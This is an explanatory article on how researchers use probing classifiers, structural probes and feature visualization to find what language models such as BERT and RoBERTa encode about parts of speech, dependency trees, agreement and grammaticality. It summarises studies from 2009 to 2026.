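# Probing classifiers and generative visualization as ways to find what language models know about linguistic structure

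## Representations, probes and visualized features

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Although nobody gives it rules of grammar or a list of facts, its output is mostly grammatical and often factually right, so training must leave something inside it that serves as grammar and factual knowledge. Researchers use two families of methods to try to find out what that is. In the first, they train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a labelled property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the numbers the model computes while it processes a sentence. The second, generative visualization, produces or picks out text that shows what a part of the model responds to or what one of its internal vectors contains. Early work on the insides of networks went on separately in language processing and computer vision,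 as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and the two families still reflect that split.

### From words to vectors

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", every word would normally be one token, while a rarer word such as "cabinetmaker" might be split into two or three. The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned in training that is the same wherever the token occurs. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors, mixing in information from other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation at that layer. A representation is contextual when it depends on the surrounding words. For example, "table" has one embedding,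 but its later representations differ between a sentence about furniture and one about statistics.

A neuron is one coordinate of such a vector. A direction is given by any vector $w$ of length 1, and the sum $w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots$ gives the position of the representation $h$ along it. A neuron is the special case in which $w$ has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Ordinary training doesn't force a property such as "plural" to line up with one neuron, and the property may well lie along a direction that combines many neurons.

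In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) trained an LSTM to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running state. The direction along which the trained network's 50-dimensional word embeddings varied most separated singular nouns from plural nouns almost perfectly. The network received every word as an indivisible symbol, so it could not have learned the distinction from the final "-s", and the nouns were not labeled as singular or plural.

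Models also differ in which neighbours can influence a token. In a left-to-right model a representation depends only on the token itself and the tokens before it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built a bidirectional model, in which the words on both sides shape the representation at every layer. (ELMo, a slightly earlier model that also turns up often in the probing literature, joins two LSTMs, one for each reading direction, whose training was separate. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) calls it "shallowly bidirectional" for that reason.)

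This difference affects what a probe can show. Suppose a probe detects "the subject is plural" in the representation of "cabinet" in the example sentence. In a left-to-right model that information can only have come from "keys", three words back, but in BERT it might have come from "are", the next word, and the model need not have computed anything about subjects. Much of the classic probing work used BERT, while the models behind current chat assistants are nearly all left-to-right, so a result for one kind of model may not hold for the other.

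### One sentence and its grammar

The part of speech of a word is its grammatical class: noun, verb, preposition and so on. A dependency tree goes further and attaches every word but one to another word, its head, with a label for the relation between them. The remaining word is the root. Researchers usually take their trees from treebanks, collections of sentences that come with a grammatical analysis. The best-known scheme is Universal Dependencies, a community project whose second version, as *Universal Dependencies v2* (2020) describes it, had treebanks for 90 languages, with parts of speech, features such as number, and syntactic relations. Its rules give the example sentence this analysis:

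| Word | Part of speech | Head | Relation to head |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | keys | determiner |
| keys | noun, plural | table | subject |
| to | preposition | cabinet | case marker |
| the | determiner | cabinet | determiner |
| cabinet | noun, singular | keys | modifier |
| are | auxiliary verb, plural | table | copula |
| on | preposition | table | case marker |
| the | determiner | table | determiner |
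| table | noun, singular | none | root |

Most people who learned grammar at school will be surprised to find "table" at the top. Universal Dependencies treats "Bill is from California" the same way under its entry for the copula, *cop*, with both "Bill" and "is" attached to "California". According to its guidelines, this is because many languages often or always leave out the verb "to be" in such sentences (Russian has, word for word, "Ivan best dancer"), and the scheme is meant to give similar trees to similar sentences across languages. Linzen and colleagues drew the more familiar tree, in which "keys" attaches directly to the verb. Neither tree is wrong, but a probe for syntax is scored against whichever scheme the annotators followed, so part of any score reflects how well the model's representations happen to suit that scheme.

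In both trees, "keys" is the subject. An English present-tense verb agrees in number with the head of its subject, so the verb is "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Linzen and colleagues call a noun like "cabinet" an agreement attractor, meaning one that stands between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject. A model that made each verb agree with the latest noun would do well on most sentences but fail whenever that noun was an attractor, so agreement is a convenient test of whether a model tracks structure or only word order.

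Their number prediction task tests this by giving a network the start of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", from which it must predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. Their LSTM, trained directly on the task, made errors in only 0.83% of cases. But a baseline network that received only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, made errors in just 4.2%, so around 95% of the sentences need no syntax. The harder sentences, in which the last noun before the verb was an attractor, are more informative because the full network made errors in about 6% of them and the nouns-only network in 46%.

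When Linzen and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next word, it did worse than chance on the harder cases, and they concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to learn agreement. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) reports that Gulordava and colleagues contradicted this conclusion in 2018, when they found high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian for LSTMs trained only to predict the next word. They gave the network the beginning of a sentence and compared the probabilities it assigned to the singular and plural verb.

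### Three meanings of "the model knows"

Suppose a model gives "are" a much higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". We can describe this behaviour by saying that the model knows the subject is plural. If we also mean this as a claim about the model's internals, it could mean three different things, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

Saying that a model represents the number of a subject may mean that the number is decodable, so that someone can train a probe to predict it from a representation. Linear probes were designed to test this. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) frame the question as whether any information about a given factor is present in a given part of the model.

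The model may also use information about the subject's number to choose the verb. A probe cannot establish this by itself, because it is trained separately after the model, and the model's output plays no part in that training. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, says that early probing work largely assumed such use. The direct test is an intervention that changes the representation of "cabinet" to encode a singular subject, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether "is" becomes more probable than "are".

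A researcher may instead claim that a component, such as a neuron or a direction, responds specifically to plural subjects. A strong response to plural subjects is not enough to show this. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) give an example from an image classifier. An image generated to activate the output neuron for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to activate the "impala" neuron strongly too, because the animals look alike. To show specificity, researchers have to check which other inputs activate the component and which other components respond to the same input.

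Whether a probe can decode a property, whether the model uses it, and whether a single neuron represents it are separate questions. A probe might still decode the subject's number at the word "table", after the verb has appeared and the model no longer needs the number. A model might use number but spread it over hundreds of neurons, none of which responds to number alone. And a neuron might respond only to plural subjects, yet deleting it might make no difference because other neurons carry the same signal.

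### Linear probes

The recipe for a probe is short. Run the model on many sentences, store the representation $h$ of each token at some layer, and train a classifier on pairs of representations and labels while the model itself stays frozen. In the linear version the classifier computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. For parts of speech, $W$ has one row per class, and each row defines a direction: the further $h$ lies along the "noun" row, the higher the score for "noun". A linear probe is therefore a set of directions that someone has found with the help of labels. The researcher then measures accuracy on words that were not in the probe's training data, and usually repeats the whole procedure at every layer.

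Alain and Bengio proposed probes for image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last point they measured.

The improvement with depth is odd because no layer can add information about the input, as "Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes" points out. If $X$ determines $Y$ and $Z$ is computed from $Y$ alone, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The raw pixels must therefore contain at least as much information about the category as any later layer does, and it is the form of the information that improves with depth. The paper compares a photograph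 of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the same file, which contains everything in the picture but is useless to someone who must recognize the lion and run. Similarly, the plain string of words in a sentence already contains whatever a parser needs to find the subject. A successful linear probe thus supports a claim about how easy a property is to extract, which is more modest and more interesting than the claim that the information is present.

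Language researchers had arrived at much the same idea slightly earlier. Belinkov traces it to Köhn and to Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on static word embeddings in 2015, and to Shi, Padhi and Knight, who probed a translation network for syntax in 2016. Unlike older translation systems, the new ones had no grammar built in, and people wanted to know whether they had learned it anyway.

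Two limits of probing were clear from the start. The researcher must choose the property in advance and have labelled data for it, so a probe cannot find a category that nobody thought of. High accuracy is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because the probe may learn some of the task itself and because even an untrained network's representations can help it. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw the probe's error drop from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random.

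### Activation maximization

The second approach has an ancestor in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat one image after another while they recorded from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular angle. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, carried the idea over to artificial neurons, with the difference that they could compute the preferred image where Hubel and Wiesel had to stumble on it. If $a(x)$ is the activation of a chosen neuron on input $x$, they looked for

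$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} a(x),$$

the input of fixed size $\rho$ that makes the neuron respond most. (Without a fixed size, one could often raise the activation just by making the pixels more extreme.) The search starts from random pixels. At each step one computes the gradient, which tells how a small change in every pixel would alter the activation, moves the image a little in that direction, and rescales it. This is the procedure that trains networks, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

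An alternative to optimizing an input is to look up the real images on which the neuron responds most. Erhan and colleagues saw two difficulties with this. One has to decide how many images to keep and what they have in common, and often only part of an image causes the response. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, where the cause could be either the bird or the branch. An optimized input should contain only what causes the response.

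The first results were better than expected. Nine searches from different random starting points mostly ended in the same pattern, and when Erhan and colleagues fed each neuron's pattern to the other neurons, they found it was mostly specific to the neuron it came from. But the images were small, either handwritten digits or patches of 12 by 12 pixels. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the searches no longer ended in the same pattern, and the researchers suspected that the method had worked earlier because the data were so simple.

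On larger networks, the plain method produces high-frequency patterns that excite the neuron strongly but look like noise. Researchers therefore maximized $a(x) - R(x)$, where $R(x)$ is a penalty for unnatural images. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such penalties and obtained much more recognizable pictures. In the same month, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka's *Inceptionism* (2015), the post that introduced what became known as DeepDream, produced images of bananas from random noise by requiring neighbouring pixels to correlate as they do in photographs. The stronger the penalty, the less certain one can be whether a feature of the picture comes from the network or from the penalty.

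By 2017, when Olah and colleagues described the method in detail in *Feature Visualization*, it could produce striking images for most parts of a large classifier. Some of these images were hard to reconcile with the idea that neurons are the natural unit of analysis. One neuron, for example, responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Olah and colleagues also optimized images for random directions in activation space and found that these often looked meaningful too, though less often than the images for single neurons. They wrote that they had almost no idea how to choose good directions.

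Visualizing features in image models still looked promising. Pixels vary continuously, so an image can be changed in small steps along the gradient, and every step yields another image. People can also judge the result at a glance, and Erhan and colleagues stated that their techniques assume inputs that people can look at and understand. The images showed a coherent progression across layers, which Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) summarized as edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. They could also show something that no one had thought to label. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images of dumbbells, the images included a muscular arm, presumably because the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell without one. A probe for "dumbbell" would have reported high accuracy without revealing this association.

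There was reason to hope that language networks would be just as easy to interpret. Barez et al. report that in 2015 and 2016, Karpathy et al. and Li et al. inspected the neurons of recurrent networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation and syntactic structure. Optimizing an input for such a neuron is harder, because text consists of discrete tokens, and a word like "cabinet" can't be adjusted in small steps to activate the neuron more strongly.

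## What classifiers trained on representations find about syntax

Probes work on ordinary, unmodified sentences, so discrete tokens are not an obstacle. Treebanks already had the grammatical labels needed to train them.

### A probing experiment from start to finish

In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) ran a fairly typical experiment on RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design and an improved training procedure. They froze the model, ran it on sentences from an English Universal Dependencies treebank, and stored the vectors from layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12. The treebank labels whole words, but RoBERTa splits some words into several tokens, each with its own vector. They reduced these to one vector per word, trying the average, the largest value of each coordinate, and the first token alone. Each word then had one vector per layer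 and one of 17 part-of-speech labels. They trained a small classifier, two linear layers with a simple nonlinear function between them, on these pairs and used separate validation sentences to decide when to stop.

The classifier gave 95.6% of words the right part of speech. Some words need context to label, such as "dogs", which is a noun in "He chases the dogs" and a verb in "The sailor dogs the hatch", but many have the same part of speech nearly everywhere. When each word type got a random label instead, the classifier still reached 63% accuracy, so it can evidently memorize a good deal.

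Starace and colleagues joined each word's vector to its head's vector and trained a classifier to choose which of 36 relations links the two words. It was right 90.9% of the time. Given "keys" and "table" from the earlier example sentence, such a classifier should output "subject". The treebank already identifies "table" as the head, so the 90.9% doesn't measure parsing accuracy, which also depends on finding each word's head.

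They then used the classifier to find which categories overlap. They averaged the vectors of all words that the classifier had labelled as auxiliaries, subtracted this average from the vectors of verbs, and ran the classifier again. Its accuracy on verbs fell by 53%. Subtracting the average verb vector from the auxiliaries lowered accuracy on them by only 11%, and subtracting random vectors changed little. RoBERTa therefore seems to represent the two classes partly in the same way, which an accuracy score alone would not have revealed. This overlap makes sense because auxiliaries are a kind of verb.

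### From whole sentences to pairs of words

Before 2018, many systems compressed a sentence into a single vector, and it was unclear what information that vector kept. *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten tasks to find out, each with 100,000 training sentences from books. The probe always receives only the sentence vector. The table gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer, the accuracy of a simple classifier given the words in the sentence but not their order, and an estimated ceiling, all in percent.

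| Task | Question about the sentence | Commonest answer | Words only | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Which of six length ranges is it in? | 20.0 | 22.7 | 100 |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 words does it contain? | 0.5 | 97.8 | 100 |
| Tree depth | How deep is its parse tree, from 5 to 12 levels? | 17.9 | 24.1 | 84.0 |
| Top constituents | Which phrases is it made of at the top level? | 5.0 | 41.9 | 84.0 |
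| Bigram shift | Have two neighbouring words changed places? | 50.0 | 49.5 | 98.0 |
| Tense | Is the main verb present or past? | 50.0 | 77.7 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | Is the subject singular or plural? | 50.0 | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| Object number | Is the object singular or plural? | 50.0 | 64.0 | 86.5 |
| Odd man out | Has another noun or verb replaced the original? | 50.0 | 38.0 | 81.2 |
| Coordination inversion | Have two joined clauses changed places? | 50.0 | 50.5 | 85.0 |

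The ceilings below 100% have two causes. Software labeled the sentences for tree depth, top constituents, tense and number, and it sometimes made mistakes. The ceiling for each of these tasks is the software's accuracy, which one of the researchers estimated by checking 200 sentences per task. In the tasks with altered sentences, the change sometimes happens to produce an acceptable sentence ("He pulled out the large round onion", where the book had "cork"), so the ceiling is the accuracy of human judges.

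Conneau and colleagues tried to rule out shortcuts. Deep trees tend to belong to long sentences, so they sampled sentences to remove the correlation. No subject noun in the test set for subject number occurred as a subject in training, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing a list of plurals. Even so, a plain average of word embeddings, which carries no information about word order, did very well on tense, subject number and object number, because words in the same sentence often share tense or number. In 95.2% of the test sentences for tense, the main verb had the same tense as most verbs in the sentence, and in 75.9% of those for subject number, the subject had the same number as most nouns. A probe can therefore appear to have found the subject when it has only detected whether most nouns are singular or plural. This problem also affects the agreement task of Linzen and colleagues.

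The average of word embeddings also beat the word-counting classifier on top constituents and was well above chance on tree depth, which is harder to explain. It performed at chance on bigram shift, odd man out and coordination inversion, so success on these tasks is better evidence that a vector contains something beyond the sentence's words.

Once models such as ELMo and BERT computed a separate contextual vector for every token, researchers could test what the vectors of individual words and phrases encode. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) introduced edge probing, in which the classifier receives only the vectors of one or two spans of words. For example, it might receive the vectors of a verb and a noun phrase and have to predict whether the noun phrase names the one who acts or the thing acted upon. This usually depends on the rest of the sentence, which the classifier can only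 learn about from the span vectors. The baseline is a classifier trained on the same tasks with ordinary word embeddings, which don't vary with context. If the words "chef" and "cook" are enough to predict the answer, the baseline can get it right too, so only the improvement over the baseline is a result of context.

### Do BERT's layers form a pipeline?

Traditional language software worked in stages. One program assigned parts of speech, another used them to build a parse tree, and later programs identified names, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) applied edge probing to BERT layer by layer and concluded that the model represents these steps in different regions, in the same order.

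They located each task in two ways, as their conference poster lays out. In one, the probe receives a weighted mixture of all layers and learns the weights $s^{(\ell)}$, which add up to one, together with its other parameters. The centre of gravity $\sum_\ell \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$ then shows how deep the most useful layers are. The other method trains a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement in score when layer $\ell$ becomes available, the expected layer is

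$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

Parts of speech came earliest, followed by parsing, names, semantic roles and coreference.

These are averages, which can suggest a precise location where there is none. If the score on a task rises by ten points at layer 1 and by another ten at layer 5, the expected layer is 3, although nothing happened there. Tenney and colleagues also followed individual sentences through the layers and found that BERT often revised a low-level decision, such as a part of speech, after higher-level information had settled an ambiguity, and they did not claim that each sentence passes through the stages in strict order. In a traditional software pipeline, a later program could not normally correct an earlier one, so even by their account BERT only loosely resembles a pipeline.

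Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined this work and an earlier study by Jawahar and colleagues, and concluded that the separation into layers "lacks conclusive empirical support". Their probe, GridLoc, accounts for a token's position in the sentence, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed, as well as the layer. Using it, they found other regularities stronger than the effect of depth. They still think BERT's structure has a linguistic basis, but they don't think depth is the best way to explain it.

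The layers that Starace and colleagues chose for their experiments also fit the pipeline poorly. In RoBERTa they chose layer 3 for both parts of speech and syntactic relations. In a multilingual relative of RoBERTa they chose layer 12 for Greek parts of speech and layer 9 for Greek relations, the reverse of the order the pipeline predicts. This is weak evidence, because they tried only five layers and had other criteria besides accuracy. Still, if the order held for transformers in general, it ought to be easier to see.

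### Finding a whole tree in the vectors

An edge probe classifies words or pairs of words chosen in advance. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether the spatial arrangement of a sentence's vectors mirrors its entire parse tree.

Their method, which Hewitt explains in the post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, relies on trees and vector spaces both having distances. The distance $d(w_i, w_j)$ between two words in a tree is the number of edges on the path between them. In "The old keys rattle", the word "keys" attaches to "rattle", and "The" and "old" both attach to "keys". "The" is one edge from "keys" and two edges from "old" and from "rattle". The distances determine the tree, because an edge joins two words exactly when the distance between them is 1. If the distances between vectors matched the distances in the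 tree, one could recover the tree from the vectors.

There is no reason to expect a match for the whole vectors, which also have to encode what the words mean and much else. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for a matrix $B$ that keeps only the part of each vector where the match holds. The squared distance after this transformation is

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 = (h_i - h_j)^\top B^\top B\,(h_i - h_j),$$

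and they chose $B$ to bring it as close as possible to the distance in the tree, over all pairs of words in all training sentences:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d(w_i, w_j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \,\Big|.$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$, and dividing by its square prevents long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating. The same $B$ has to work for every sentence. $B$ has about 49,000 adjustable numbers when it has 64 rows, a common choice, and the 768 columns that the smaller version of BERT requires.

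In his post, Hewitt says only that matching the tree to squared distances worked considerably better in practice, but the example shows why plain distances would fail. "The", "old" and "rattle" would each have to be 1 away from "keys" and 2 away from one another. Two points that are both 1 away from "keys" can be 2 apart only if "keys" is halfway between them. "Old" and "rattle" would then both have to be at the point opposite "The", so the distance between them would be 0 instead of 2. Squared distances avoid this problem. If each edge of the tree has length 1 and its own direction, at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of edges on the path between them.

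Suppose that $B$ has three rows and sends "keys" to $(0,0,0)$, "The" to $(1,0,0)$, "old" to $(0,1,0)$ and "rattle" to $(0,0,1)$. Then every squared distance is exactly right. Now suppose that "old" lands at $(0.7, 0.8, 0)$ instead, which is too close to "The":

| Pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance, perfect fit | Squared distance, "old" misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The, keys | 1 | 1 | 1 |
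| old, keys | 1 | 1 | 1.13 |
| keys, rattle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The, old | 2 | 2 | 0.73 |
| The, rattle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| old, rattle | 2 | 2 | 2.13 |

Researchers turn the distances into a tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the words at the lowest total distance. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) names Prim's algorithm, which starts from one word and keeps adding the nearest unconnected one. The perfect fit gives the correct tree. In the misplaced version, the algorithm joins "old" to "The" and misses the edge between "old" and "keys", so it recovers two of the three edges, or 67%. This percentage, called the undirected unlabelled attachment score, is the usual score for a structural probe.

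The score is undirected because distance is symmetric and can't show which of two connected words is the head. Hewitt and Manning dealt with this separately. They fitted another matrix so that the squared length $\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$ would match the depth of the word, meaning its number of steps from the root. The depths in the example are 0 for "rattle", 1 for "keys" and 2 for "The" and "old", and of two connected words the shallower one is the head. (In the perfect fit, moving all four points so that "rattle" is at the origin gives exactly these squared lengths.)

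Hewitt and Manning trained their probes on the Penn Treebank, a large collection of parsed English, and tested every layer of ELMo and BERT. Their main baseline was ELMo's lowest layer, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Two other baselines mixed in the neighbouring words in simple ways that involved no learned parsing. The probe found tree-like distances in ELMo and BERT but not in the baselines, and Hewitt and Manning took this as evidence that the geometry of the vectors implicitly contains entire syntax trees. The comparison matters because $B$ is fitted to human-made trees. If the fitting alone could produce a parser, it should have produced one from the baseline vectors too.

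Hewitt's post also examines agreement, using four sentences with a growing number of plural attractors between a singular subject and its verb. The probe on BERT's largest version kept the subject and verb close together, although other parts of the trees were wrong. The distances looked much the same when the verb was changed to the plural, which made the sentence ungrammatical. This suggests that BERT, which has access to the verb's form, did more than match a singular verb to the only singular noun, though a handful of pictures can't establish this.

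Others soon extended the method. Chi, Hewitt and Manning fitted it to multilingual BERT in 2020 and found that a single matrix recovered tree distances across languages, as *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) recounts. The same thesis reports that in most languages BERT and ELMo fitted Universal Dependencies better than a variant with more traditional heads. The Polar Probe of *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) uses the direction between two words as well as their distance, and can predict the type of a relation and which word is the head.

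### Nonsense words and the role of meaning

A probe might link "chef" to "cooked" because chefs cook, regardless of the sentence's grammar. Ordinary text can't rule this out, because words that are related grammatically are usually related in meaning too. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), Maudslay and Cotterell tested this with sentences they called Jabberwocky, after Lewis Carroll's poem. They replaced the meaningful words with invented ones and kept the grammar intact. "The old keys rattle" might become "The blen vorps strell", in which an English speaker can still tell that "vorps" is the subject.

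Maudslay and Cotterell trained two kinds of probe, the structural probe and the perceptron probe, on ordinary sentences and tested them on nonsense. Both compute distances with the same formula, but the perceptron probe is trained to get the minimum spanning tree right, whether or not the individual distances are correct. Both did worse on nonsense than on ordinary text for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT, though in most cases they still beat the baselines. Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that syntactic probes don't properly isolate syntax.

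The drop may also occur because the models process invented words poorly. "Vorps" was not in the training data, and a model will probably split it into unfamiliar pieces, so its representation of the sentence may be worse. Some evidence suggests that models' behaviour suffers too, since their performance on agreement often declines when the words are rare or invented. In either case, the models' syntax is less independent of vocabulary than a human speaker's. The probe's remaining accuracy after the drop is the better estimate of how much grammar it can recover without help from meaning.

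More recent work points to a similar dependence on particular words. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained structural probes on five models, ranging in size from BERT to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, and calculated the attachment score for each of 42 grammatical relations. The scores varied widely. Probes did best on fixed expressions and on passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was eaten". They did worst on links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". They did better on objects than on subjects. Frequency does not explain the pattern, because adverbial clauses like the one about the oven are roughly as common in the treebank as passive auxiliaries.

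Three properties of a relation together explained 74% of the variation in score between relations in BERT. Two of them concern the number of words between the head and its dependent, and the effect of distance confirms a finding of *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025). If Vigneaux and colleagues used natural logarithms, their figures imply that doubling every distance would lower the expected score by about 17 percentage points. The third property is how diverse the heads are. Vigneaux and colleagues measured this as an entropy that counts similar words as nearly the same word, and each additional bit lowered the expected score by about 8 points. If a model represented "subject of" as an abstract relation, it should matter little whether the verbs resemble one another, so they see the result as a limit on abstraction in language models. It could also be a limit of the probe, which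 has to handle all verbs with one linear map.

They repeated the analysis on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words in random order, and the pattern disappeared. The pattern therefore depends on something models learn from word order, not just on which words tend to occur together.

### What 337 articles add up to

Most of these experiments cover one or two models in one language. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) systematically reviews research on syntax in transformers, the type of network to which BERT and nearly all current language models belong. It covers 337 articles published by the end of July 2025, selected from 636 candidates. Of these, 147 used probes, and 85% of those 147 reported recovering syntactic information from the representations. The rest had mixed results or failed to recover it.

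The 85% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it counts the original researchers' conclusions, and a modest improvement over a weak baseline can count as much as a nearly complete tree. Graichen and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones. They still think the literature shows a non-trivial amount of syntactic knowledge, and publication bias alone seems unlikely to produce so many successes with such varied methods. But they noticed that probing succeeded about equally often for all kinds of grammar, whereas the models' behaviour is clearly better for some, such as agreement, than for others, such as negation. Because probing gives positive results for nearly everything, it is a poor measure of how well a model has learned any particular thing.

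Fifty-six studies reported which layers their probes worked best on, most often the middle ones. These studies usually describe the middle layers as better for syntax, not as the only place to find it, and they differ on where the middle layers end and the upper layers begin. Graichen and colleagues favour the view that representations change gradually, with overlapping stages, rather than following a strict pipeline.

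The evidence is also narrow. Across the whole review, 30% of the results concern BERT itself and 58% concern BERT or one of its variants. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles and one of the languages studied in 91%. Probing also became less common while left-to-right models were taking over. The number of probing studies on bidirectional models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Belinkov's criticisms had appeared.

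### Probing for grammaticality

Two studies from 2026 help fill this gap. Both test whether a left-to-right model's representation of a sentence shows that the sentence is grammatical. The usual test of grammatical knowledge is behavioural. It checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the point of grammar at issue ("These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump"). BLiMP, the standard English collection, has 67 datasets of such pairs. Probability works much less well for sentences that aren't paired, because it also depends on length, how common the words are and how plausible the content is. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people probably write it more often than many correct sentences about unusual events.

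In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes without any human judgements of grammaticality. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged each one by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. The probes were trained to distinguish the originals from the damaged versions using the model's representation of the last token, usually a full stop, because a left-to-right model has processed the whole sentence by then. Although real mistakes rarely look like this damage, the probes outperformed the models' own probabilities on BLiMP and two other English collections, in six models with one to nine billion parameters.

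Probability did better than the probe on pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but only one is plausible. This reversal is the most persuasive part of the study, because a probe that had found only a general signal of how normal a sentence is should have done well on plausibility too.

The English probe also worked to some extent in other languages. Wang and colleagues scored sentences one at a time and report the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, so guessing would give 0.5. In Gemma-2-9B, the largest model they tested, the probe reached 0.83 in Swedish and 0.65 in Russian, while probability reached 0.66 and 0.47. On Dutch minimal pairs, probability was still slightly better, at 86% correct against the probe's 84%.

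Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, studied more models with an even simpler probe. They averaged the representations of grammatical sentences to get $\mu^1$ and those of ungrammatical sentences to get $\mu^0$, and used the difference $\theta = \mu^1 - \mu^0$ as the probe. After centring, a sentence $x$ counts as grammatical if $\theta \cdot x > 0$. They fitted nothing else, so the probe can learn very little of the task by itself. They took their training sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, and tested the probe on BLiMP in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

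A probe succeeded on a dataset if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes with shuffled labels, and higher by at least 5%. Probes succeeded on 13.4% of the 67 datasets for the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. For every other model they succeeded on at least 27 datasets, and larger models generally did better. A successful probe can still be wrong about many sentences. In the five models with the strongest signal, successful probes averaged about 67% accuracy on English.

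Li and Kim did more than most to rule out other explanations. Forty of the datasets had labels for the word where the ungrammatical sentence goes wrong. Probes could not tell the two sentences apart at the word before it, where both are still grammatical, but began to do so at the labeled word. Probes trained on one kind of error mostly worked on others. To separate grammar from probability, Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points, although a probe that relied on probability should have failed. About 11% of the grammaticality probes also picked up differences in other properties, such as plausibility and truth, compared with 56% that worked on other grammaticality datasets.

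The two studies reach different conclusions about whether probes are better than probabilities. Li and Kim also let their probe choose between the sentences of each minimal pair, which makes the comparison fair. It scored up to 13.4 points lower than probability in small models and up to 6.9 points higher in large ones. Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from their set-ups. Wang and colleagues tested only models with at least a billion parameters, trained their probe on far more sentences and picked the best layer, usually one in the middle, while Li and Kim always used the last layer. The results also depend on the grammar being tested. The probe does better on some BLiMP datasets in nearly every model, while probability does better on others.

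Grammaticality and probability seem to be related inside a model. Wang and colleagues found only a weak to moderate correlation between the two scores, mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, but they could also predict a sentence's probability fairly well from the same kind of representation. Adding the probability to the probe as an extra input did not consistently improve results, possibly because the representation already contained any useful information the probability provided.

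A grammaticality probe still worked well on BLiMP when a penalty that forces most of its weights to zero cut its input to about ten neurons, or 0.01% of the neurons in all layers combined. Probes on randomly chosen neurons did worse, especially when there were very few neurons, but better than one would expect if only a few specialized neurons carried the signal. Information about grammaticality thus seems to be spread through much of the network but more concentrated in some neurons than in others.

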